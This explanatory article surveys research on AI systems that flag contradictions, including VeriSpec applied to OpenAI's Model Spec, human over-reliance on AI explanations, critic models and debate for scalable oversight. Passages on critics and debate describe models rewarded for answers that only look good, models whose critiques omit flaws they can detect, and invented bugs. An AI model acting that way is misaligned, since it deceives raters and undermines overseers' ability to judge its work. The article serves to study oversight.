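Some rules lose too much of their meaning when translated into logic for a solver to be useful. OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave, is full of "should", "may", "typically", examples and exceptions. Xie and colleagues built VeriSpec to look for contradictions in it without translating it into logic. They extracted 405 rules from the version of 18 August 2026, each with a condition for when it applies and the behaviour it requires. Each rule also has an authority level. Higher-level rules override lower-level ones, so only rules at the same level can contradict each other.

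Checking every pair would mean more than 80,000 comparisons. VeriSpec instead sorts the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, all at one level, and Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times. Xie and colleagues define two rules i and j as inconsistent if

∃s. A_i = A_j ∧ P_i(s, C_ij) ∧ P_j(s, C_ij) ∧ UNSAT(Q_i(s, C_ij), Q_j(s, C_ij))

∃s means "there is a situation s". A is a rule's authority level, P is the condition under which it applies, and Q is the behaviour it requires. C_ij is the context of the two rules, which consists of their full statements and any relevant examples, definitions and guidance on trade-offs. UNSAT means that no behaviour meets both requirements. Two rules of equal authority are therefore inconsistent if some feasible situation triggers both and no response can satisfy both, even taking the context into account.

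Under this definition, the model may report a pair only if it describes a concrete situation in which both rules apply, argues that no response satisfies both, and argues that the context does not resolve the conflict.

One confirmed report describes a conflict between two rules about a model's output. The first says that a model asked to transform a text should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. The second says that code meant for use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors". In the report's example, a user pastes in code with a syntax error, asks the model to add explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. If the model leaves the error, the code won't run, but fixing it changes something the user didn't mention. The report also considers returning the code unchanged with a note about the error, but the Model Spec's guidance on transformations excludes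 such notes when the user wants only the output. Nothing in the context ranks one rule above the other.

This is a good claim to check because the reader can picture the request and try out other responses. It is still open to dispute, because "typically" allows exceptions, and a strict reader could say that broken code supplied by the user is one.

Another confirmed report has a more serious weakness. A user describes conduct that put their child at risk and asks to be told that they're not a bad mother. Under one rule, the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness in sensitive answers, while another prohibits flattery. Because the first rule only permits politeness, an assistant that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, so there is no inconsistency by the definition above. The two passages do favor different responses, and OpenAI might want to clarify them. Two reviewers accepted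 the claim, but the definition gives a reader precise grounds for disagreeing with them.

The other three cases are simpler. In one, a developer's program sends "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for translation and accepts only the translation. One rule forbids comments on such output, and another says the assistant should point out false premises. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the handling of false premises among the August update's clarifications, so the conflict concerns a part of the document that OpenAI had just revised. In another case, a user asks for a fictional monologue in defence of slavery, and a rule about condemning human rights violations and one about not moralising in fiction both apply. The last case depends on a local law that requires the assistant to omit information and forbids it to mention the omission.

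Xie and colleagues reported all five to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them internally.

### What the three requirements change

To measure the effect of the requirements, Xie and colleagues also gave Opus 5 the same rules, groups and context with a simpler prompt, in which they asked for inconsistent pairs and a free-text explanation but not for the three arguments.

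| | Explanation only | All three arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reported | 221 | 13 |
| Claims confirmed | 3 | 5 |
| Precision | 1.4% | 38.5% |
| Cost of running the model | $47.46 | $55.62 |
| Model cost per confirmed claim | $15.82 | $11.12 |
| Review time per confirmed claim, at an assumed 20 minutes per check | about 25 hours | 52 minutes |

The last row assumes 20 minutes per check for illustration, because Xie and colleagues did not report how long their reviewers took. At that rate, 221 checks take almost 74 hours, or about 25 hours for each of the three real finds. Thirteen checks take 4 hours and 20 minutes, or 52 minutes for each of the five real finds. To match 52 minutes per find, reviewers would have to check the 221 looser claims in 42 seconds each.

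The model costs in the table exclude reviewers' time, which would be the main expense. If that time costs a dollar a minute, review costs $52 per confirmed claim from VeriSpec, on top of the $11.12 model cost, and more than $1,470 per confirmed claim from the simpler prompt. Xie and colleagues had two people examine every claim, which doubles both review costs.

These counts are so small that the difference between three and five confirmed claims could easily be luck, and VeriSpec has four if the case of the worried mother is left out. The confirmations also depend on the judgement of two reviewers, who settled their disagreements by discussion. But the fall from 221 claims to 13 is far too large to be chance. Neither method's recall has been measured, and a model that must justify its claims may leave out a real conflict that it can't justify well.

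For most of the simpler prompt's false claims, something in the document resolved the apparent contradiction: an explicit exception, a worked example, the order of authority, or a response that satisfied both rules. Sami and colleagues had already reduced false claims by showing the model the clauses around each passage. In the VeriSpec comparison, both prompts included the context, so the improvement came from making the model account for it.

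The requirements alone were not enough. When Xie and colleagues applied them to one section of the Model Spec at a time, the model made 10 claims, and reviewers confirmed one. It could not find the conflict over broken code because the two rules are in different sections. In two other versions, the researchers gave the model the whole document and asked for inconsistencies without the three arguments. The model made 25 claims across these two versions, all false. For example, it reported that a permission to transform texts contradicted the bans on certain content, although the passage granting the permission explicitly covers such content.

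Even with all three arguments, 8 of VeriSpec's 13 claims were false. A person can test a witness situation fairly easily by imagining it and looking for a response that works. The argument about context is harder to test, and it covers only the passages that the system attached to the two rules. Even a careful argument can be wrong if the document contains an exception that the model never received. A reader can judge such an argument better if the AI lists where it searched and which words it searched for.

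### A template for a checkable claim

The table below combines these requirements in a form that an AI could fill in for each claim. One column covers the two valve entries, and the other covers the two rules about inspections and flushing.

| Part of the claim | The two entries | The two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact spans | "Valve 12 closed 09:10", control-room log, line 41; "Valve 12 open at 11:30", inspection sheet, line 6 | "Valve 12 must stay closed during inspections", manual, rule 8; "Operators must open Valve 12 whenever they flush the line", manual, rule 23 |
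| Calculation or witness situation | Closed at 09:10 and not moved, so still closed at 11:30; the sheet has it open | A flush is due at 11:30, while an inspection is in progress |
| Why both cannot hold | A valve cannot be open and closed at once | Flushing needs the valve open, and the inspection needs it closed |
| Linking assumptions | Same valve: checked, the site plan shows one Valve 12. Clocks agree: not checked. "Open" describes the valve, not the inspection item: not checked. Valve did not move: see the search below | The flush cannot wait until the inspection ends: not checked |
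| Search for a resolving passage | Log, 09:10 to 11:30, for "Valve 12": no other entry. Maintenance notebook: not available | Manual, rules 1 to 40, for "flush", "inspection" and "priority": no exception or ranking |
| What would refute the claim | An entry showing that somebody opened the valve after 09:10 | A rule that postpones flushing, or ranks one rule above the other |

Before a person sees this, a program can look for the quotations, repeat any arithmetic, and rerun the searches to see whether they give the stated results. A person, preferably one who knows the plant, then checks the assumptions marked "not checked". For the rules, the main question is whether a flush can wait. If it can, operators can obey both rules by finishing the inspection first, so the witness situation doesn't show a contradiction.

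An AI can fill in every row and still be wrong. In the entries column, its search for "Valve 12" misses the 10:45 line, where the valve is written as "V12". An operator who reads that row can notice that the search left out "V12" and run a second one in a few seconds.

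## Whether quotations and explanations help people judge AI claims

A completed template helps only if its reader notices gaps, such as the missing search for "V12". Experiments can show how often people notice such gaps. Participants usually judge an AI's answers with different kinds of help, such as quoted passages, highlighted text or a written explanation. Most of these answers are statements of fact rather than claims of contradiction, but the task is similar.

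Average accuracy can be misleading in these experiments. If an explanation makes people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, their average accuracy rises when the AI is usually right, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. So the experiments need to measure both how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones.

### Fok and Weld's argument

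Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The person then has to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails, so the person and the AI together can be more accurate than either alone.

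Many explanations only describe what influenced the AI. In another of their examples, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is genuine, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Someone checking the label has to read the whole review to find this out, so the highlights save no work. By contrast, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying so is enough to check the answer.

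Fok and Weld listed 29 published experiments and judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without an explanation. This pattern supports the argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public.

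A path drawn through the maze proves that a way through exists, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. The 10:45 log entry is like the drawn path. Claiming a contradiction is like claiming that the maze has no way through, and two quotations can't show that.

In a variant of the maze, the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expected that drawing the path to one exit would help little, but that drawing the shortest path to each would let people compare the distances. Similarly, a claim about the valve is easier to judge if the AI also shows the explanations it ruled out and the evidence against them.

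### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared how well explanations and source passages help people check claims. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia and deliberately made them hard to check. Each participant was given one of five things: no help, ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

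People judged claims correctly 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. They took about 1 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with passages. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and on those its explanations made people less accurate.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
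| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. Some said the quoted passages made the explanations convincing, even when the quotations or reasoning were wrong. Accuracy was 43% with the full passages and 35% without them, but this difference could be due to chance. With 16 people in each group, each figure in the last column comes from only about 70 judgements.

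Later experiments found much the same problem, even though ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation research, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an AI explanation.

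The table gives the results, with the last two rows calculated from the published averages. The share of wrong answers that people accepted was (a − c + 0.3) / 0.6, where a is the share of all answers they accepted and c is the share they judged correctly.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
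| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but people with passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as people with explanations. They also rejected more right answers, possibly because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm the answer. For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over people with passages was not statistically significant.

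Irons and colleagues got the explanations by asking a small open model, GPT-OSS 20B, to justify each answer, but they described it to participants as a different AI that would check the answer. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but a model told to look for mistakes might have objected more often. The result is still relevant because an AI that explains its own claim of contradiction is also justifying an answer.

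Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that evidence without a verdict can avoid this harm. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using about 72 crowdworkers for each. People rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences, taking about four minutes per rating. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the AI checker had low confidence. When the checker was right, search results and verbatim quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people's accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm.

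Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help. They relied on the verdict even though the interface displayed a warning that it could be incorrect. The interface also included a note that the quotations definitely came from the web pages but might be insufficient or irrelevant.

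Evidence stopped helping people as they gained experience. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer made them more accurate, and seeing the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An operator who knows the plant may likewise gain little from information that would help a newcomer.

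### Highlighted facts

Highlighting directs the reader to particular words in the source instead of adding an explanation. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the AI repeats the question with the key facts marked, then marks the same facts where it uses them in its answer. The interface shows these marks as coloured highlights, so a reader can match each step to its source.

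In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw highlights on every answer, and the others saw no highlights.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
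| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but students who had them caught far fewer mistakes. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because Nguyen and colleagues counted a student who ran out of time as having judged the answer wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they may have run out of time more often, which would have improved their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

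One mistake that students accepted shows how highlights can mislead. A passage about an American football game described two field goals by Garrett Hartley in the fourth quarter, then a third that ended the game. The AI highlighted the first two and answered "two", but the right answer was three. Students could see the third in the passage, just as a reader can see the 10:45 entry in the valve log, but nothing drew attention to it.

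Nguyen and colleagues estimated that highlights would still improve accuracy on typical test questions, because AI systems answer most of those correctly. If the AI is right for a share m of its answers, people's expected accuracy is

with highlights: 0.845m + 0.548(1 − m)

without highlights: 0.788m + 0.722(1 − m)

By these figures, highlights help overall only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. Many systems that report contradictions are right far less often. Suppose a system reports 100 contradictions and 20 are real. If people checked them as accurately as the students did, they would accept about 16 real contradictions and 22 false ones without highlights, and about 17 real and 36 false ones with highlights. Reviewers in practice might become more suspicious after seeing so many false claims, but the students got no feedback that would have taught them to.

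### How a pair of quotations can replace the check

These results are examples of over-reliance, which *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines as accepting an AI's incorrect recommendations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it more broadly as relying on an AI without adequate checking. A reviewer who confirms a contradiction after reading only the two quotations has over-relied under the broader definition, even if the contradiction is real. Fok and Weld similarly prefer to judge reliance by whether people had good reason to expect the AI to outperform them, not by whether the AI was right.

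The valve claim shows how checking quotations can lead a reviewer to rely too much on an AI's claim. The reviewer sees "closed" in one quotation and "open" in the other, looks up both and finds that they match the records. Because this takes only a few seconds and gives a clear result, the reviewer feels that the claim has been tested. But the reviewer has checked only the wording and hasn't read the log between the two times, and nothing on the screen suggests reading it.

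Skipping the log may even seem sensible. Jain and colleagues note that earlier research found over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its likely benefit. Reading 140 minutes of entries clearly takes effort, but a reviewer won't see the benefit unless they suspect that the log contains a passage resolving the apparent contradiction.

Explanations can also increase people's trust in an AI whose reliability they have not tested. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other group trusted the article.

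The effort needed to open the evidence probably matters too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult questions, with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Half of the AI answers came with links to web pages, but 189 people never clicked one. When the AI was wrong and links were available, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may simply have been more careful.

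By contrast, most people opened the evidence in a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Each claim came with two passages that participants could reveal with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. The two studies differed in other ways, but a short passage within the interface takes less work to read than a web page. For the valve, the interface could show the log entries between the two times below the quotations.

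Expertise may not prevent over-reliance. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, could over-trust wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Working habits may matter more. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports on 77 people who completed three tasks with an AI whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who over-relied least tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the AI's response, while those who over-relied most kept returning to the AI's text.

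### Letting readers stop early

Having less to read could make people more willing to check a claim. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rank the evidence about a claim so that readers could stop as soon as they had enough. The model chose one sentence at a time, taking into account those it had already chosen, which matters when no single sentence is enough. For example, to refute a claim that the album "Telos" was by a band formed in New York City, a reader needs one sentence that names the band and another that says it formed in Indianapolis.

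Five computer science students judged 100 claims in total. For half of their judgements, they revealed the ranked sentences one by one and stopped when they chose. For the other half, they saw only a fixed selection.

| | Ranked evidence | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

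The students read less and reached more correct verdicts with ranking than with selection. Part of the advantage came from being able to keep reading, because students given an incomplete selection had no way to get the missing sentence. The study had only five participants and has no data on checking times. It also has no separate results for right and wrong AI verdicts, because the students saw evidence without a verdict.

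Stopping early was safe in this experiment because Alt and colleagues had left out claims without enough evidence to settle them. They also inspected samples to confirm that the annotated evidence was sufficient and not contradictory. A reader checking a claim that two records conflict has no such guarantee. If an AI ranked the valve evidence in the same way, the 09:10 and 11:30 entries would probably come first, and a reader who stopped there would accept the claim. The passages most likely to refute the claim, such as any entry about moving a valve between those times, would be better placed near the top.

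### From supported answers to conflicting passages

In most of these experiments, the question was whether evidence supports an answer, which one good passage can often settle. Two accurate quotations are rarely enough to establish whether records conflict, so passages will probably help people less if the AI shows only the two that appear to conflict.

Some experiments show how well people notice contradictions that nobody has pointed out. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3%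 when the explanation was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

Si and colleagues also found that self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation, at 40.7%. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx.

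Contradictions can therefore help people catch mistakes, but many people miss them even within a single paragraph, which is a good reason to have an AI point them out. The reader's task then becomes looking for a way to resolve the conflict, and people may be worse at that after an AI has told them the conflict is real. The eight Wikipedia editors who used CLAIRE did work on real inconsistencies, but the main result was how many they found per hour, not how often they accepted a false alarm.

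In a direct test, researchers would give people pairs of records that appear to conflict. For half of the pairs, a passage elsewhere in the files would resolve the conflict. Some participants would see only the two quotations, others would also see the surrounding entries, and a third group would get a list of unchecked assumptions. The researchers would measure how long people took, how many real contradictions they confirmed and how many false ones they rejected.

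### Showing the case for and against

One response to these findings is to have the AI argue both sides. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Both results were close to those for passages alone. If an AI were right only 20% of the time, these rates would give people an overall accuracy of about 59% with either passages or two-sided explanations, and 45% with a single explanation.

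People mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing, and a model can write a convincing argument for something false. For example, ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. It correctly wrote that he ranked fifth when arguing against the claim, but simply repeated that he ranked third when arguing for it. A reader without access to the source could only choose between the two arguments.

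Jain and colleagues also had their AI argue for both verdicts. This made no significant difference to people's accuracy, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

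Making people more suspicious of the AI is not enough, because they may also reject more of its right answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that earlier remedies, such as making people think before they see the AI's advice, reduced over-reliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. It proposes measuring "error verifiability", or how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

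By that measure, an argument against the valve claim would be valuable if it quoted the 10:45 entry, because a reader could look up the entry and reject the claim. An argument that only suggested somebody might have reopened the valve would be much less useful, since models can invent such explanations for many apparent contradictions, as Chan and colleagues found. The AI should therefore have to support its arguments against a contradiction with exact quotations too, and label any explanation it can't support as a possibility that still needs checking.

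## AI critics and debate: what happens when a second model answers the first

A second model can act as a critic and look for faults in the first model's claim of a contradiction, so the first model doesn't have to supply the argument against its own claim. In the valve case, the critic's best reply would be the 10:45 entry.

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards the model for looking good. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested in critics because of this problem. People who can't judge a long program or a summary of an unfamiliar text may still be able to judge a specific criticism of it, such as "line 12 fails if the list is empty".

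### Telling that an answer is flawed and showing the flaw

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They gave people a passage of perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and asked for as many criticisms of the summary as they could find. Half of the time, people also saw eight criticisms from a model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. In one example from the training data, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned the kingdom was in a video game.

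With the model's help, people found about 50% more criticisms and took only slightly longer. They might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers had some summaries written with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and accepted 71% of those from people with help and 73% of those from people without. The model had to write a criticism even when a summary was perfect, but people apparently filtered out many of its bad suggestions.

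The texts were short enough to check in about ten minutes. With a 60-page report, rejecting a bad suggestion would take much longer.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can show people every flaw it can detect. They compared two ways of picking the better of two answers:

1. The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
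2. The model writes a criticism of each answer, a person judges whether the criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

If the model's estimates pick better answers than its criticisms do, the model has information about flaws that its criticisms leave out. This happened with summaries and one type of logic puzzle. For addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the criticisms worked better. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the gap for summaries stayed about the same size. Part of that gap may arise because a model can recognise a careless writer's style without noticing any particular mistake.

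A score like CLAIRE's can help people decide what to check first. But if the AI can't identify the conflicting passages, the checker still has to do the whole search.

### CriticGPT and invented problems

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI researchers trained on a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. To create training examples with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors tried their bugs on an existing critic and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

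One of CriticGPT's comments concerned a function that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. A programmer can confirm this by trying "/safedir2", much as a reader can confirm that two rules conflict by checking a situation in which both can't be followed.

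CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem and a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't entirely comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

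CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints, or nitpicks, much more often than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also the more likely it was to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a single number. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

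predicted rating + λ × number of problems listed

The predicted rating came from a model trained on the contractors' judgements. Raising λ (lambda) favours longer critiques, which include more real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting would help human reviewers most.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than the critiques contractors wrote alone. A reviewer can fairly easily delete a bad comment on a short piece of code, but McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over several files, which would be closer to a contradiction between records.

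### AI checkers of scientific papers

By late 2025, researchers were using general-purpose models with no special training to critique whole papers. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues built found several contradictions within papers. In one paper, the text gave 500 optimisation steps per run of an experiment, but a table five pages later gave 1,000. The checker quoted both figures and gave their locations, so the reviewer could confirm the mismatch without reading the rest of the paper.

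People upheld 83% of the checker's objections, compared with the 52.5% that financial experts upheld for GPT-5 on the FIND documents. The checker probably benefited from its narrow task, its filter for doubtful results, and a high base rate of mistakes, since it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each of the 60 sampled papers. Bianchi and colleagues did the grading themselves, and a paper's authors might have contested more of the objections.

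To measure recall, the team put 90 errors into copies of five papers that its members had co-written. The checker found 60% of the errors on average, ranging from 67% for errors in mathematics to 54% for wrong cross-references. A clean report from this checker is therefore weak evidence that a paper has no mistakes.

One of its false alarms resembles the valve claim. A paper precisely defined Z as a vector of probabilities. The checker reported that Z was not a vector of probabilities, probably because other papers tend to use that letter for something else. The definition was a resolving passage in the text given to the checker, but the filter did not remove the false alarm.

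The checker also suggested corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers judged 157 of the suggestions correct. The mistakes without suggestions were often contradictions that were hard to resolve or would require substantial rewriting.

The CMU Paper Reviewer, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers point by point. Its results cover all kinds of criticisms, not just errors.

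| Reviewer | Points graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 1,139 | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 460 | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 833 | 79.1% |

The models' points were also more significant, on average, than those of the best human reviewers. Stronger models have since replaced all three. On this evidence, an author should take an AI's objection about as seriously as one from an ordinary reviewer, and expect roughly one in six to be wrong.

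Google has offered similar tools on a large scale. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes a trial for authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. Google then offered the tool to authors at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) explains that only the authors saw the feedback and that the organisers surveyed them afterwards. A survey can show whether authors found the tool useful, but measuring precision requires someone to grade each objection, as Bianchi and colleagues did. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, warned its authors that the tool may flag correct statements and miss real flaws, and made them responsible for checking the feedback. Byrnes's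 *A review of Google's AI paper checker* calls the company's Deep Review "impressive, flawed, and historic".

zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* describes one case in which a Google model, acting as a hostile reviewer, found a bug in a cryptography paper that human readers had missed. A paper's author usually knows it well enough to dismiss a bad objection quickly, but someone comparing two unfamiliar records lacks that knowledge and might need a second critic to answer the first.

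### Debate over a claim of contradiction

In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a model's best strategy for winning would be to tell the truth.

A claim of contradiction suits this format, because one quotation can refute it. For the valve, a debate could go like this:

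1. One model asserts the conflict, quotes both entries and lists its linking assumptions.
2. A second model searches the records for a resolving passage or for evidence against one of the assumptions. It may also concede.
3. A program checks the quotations from both models.
4. A person reads the claim and the reply, opens the quoted lines in their context, and decides.

If the second model quotes the 10:45 line, the person can reject the claim almost at once. If the second model finds nothing, the claim becomes more credible, because an opponent with a reason to refute it has searched and failed. How much more credible depends on how good the search was. Let p be the share of claims that are real, and s the chance that the opponent finds the resolving passage when the claim is false. If the judge never accepts a refutation of a real contradiction, then the share of unrefuted claims that are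 real is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose an AI reports 100 contradictions, of which 20 are real, and the opponent refutes 80% of the false claims and none of the correct ones. This removes 64 of the 80 false claims, so 20 of the remaining 36 are correct, or 56%. The person still has to look at all 64 refutations, but each includes a quotation to check.

The second model must be allowed to concede that the records contradict each other, so that it has less reason to invent an explanation. It must also quote a record for every refutation, which makes an explanation harder to invent.

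### Why early debates failed and later ones worked

The first experiments with people were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write persuasive arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who hadn't read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The researchers then added a round of counter-arguments, in case judges needed to see each side answer the other, but this didn't help either (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

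*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection and got a better result. Most of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but saw short quotations that the software had verified. The judge could also ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

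The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. An AI that defends its own claim of contradiction to a reviewer is in much the same position, except that when it argues for a wrong answer, it does so by mistake.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key passage from a consultant who had an incentive to hide it, whereas in a debate the opponent could have quoted it.

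Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differed from the 2022 results of Parrish and colleagues. Judges in the 2022 experiments had 90 seconds with the full text and may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. Debaters in those experiments also knew exactly when the debate would end, so nobody could challenge a lie in the last round, whereas Michael and colleagues' debaters always had to expect another reply.

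When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, though, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little new evidence and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

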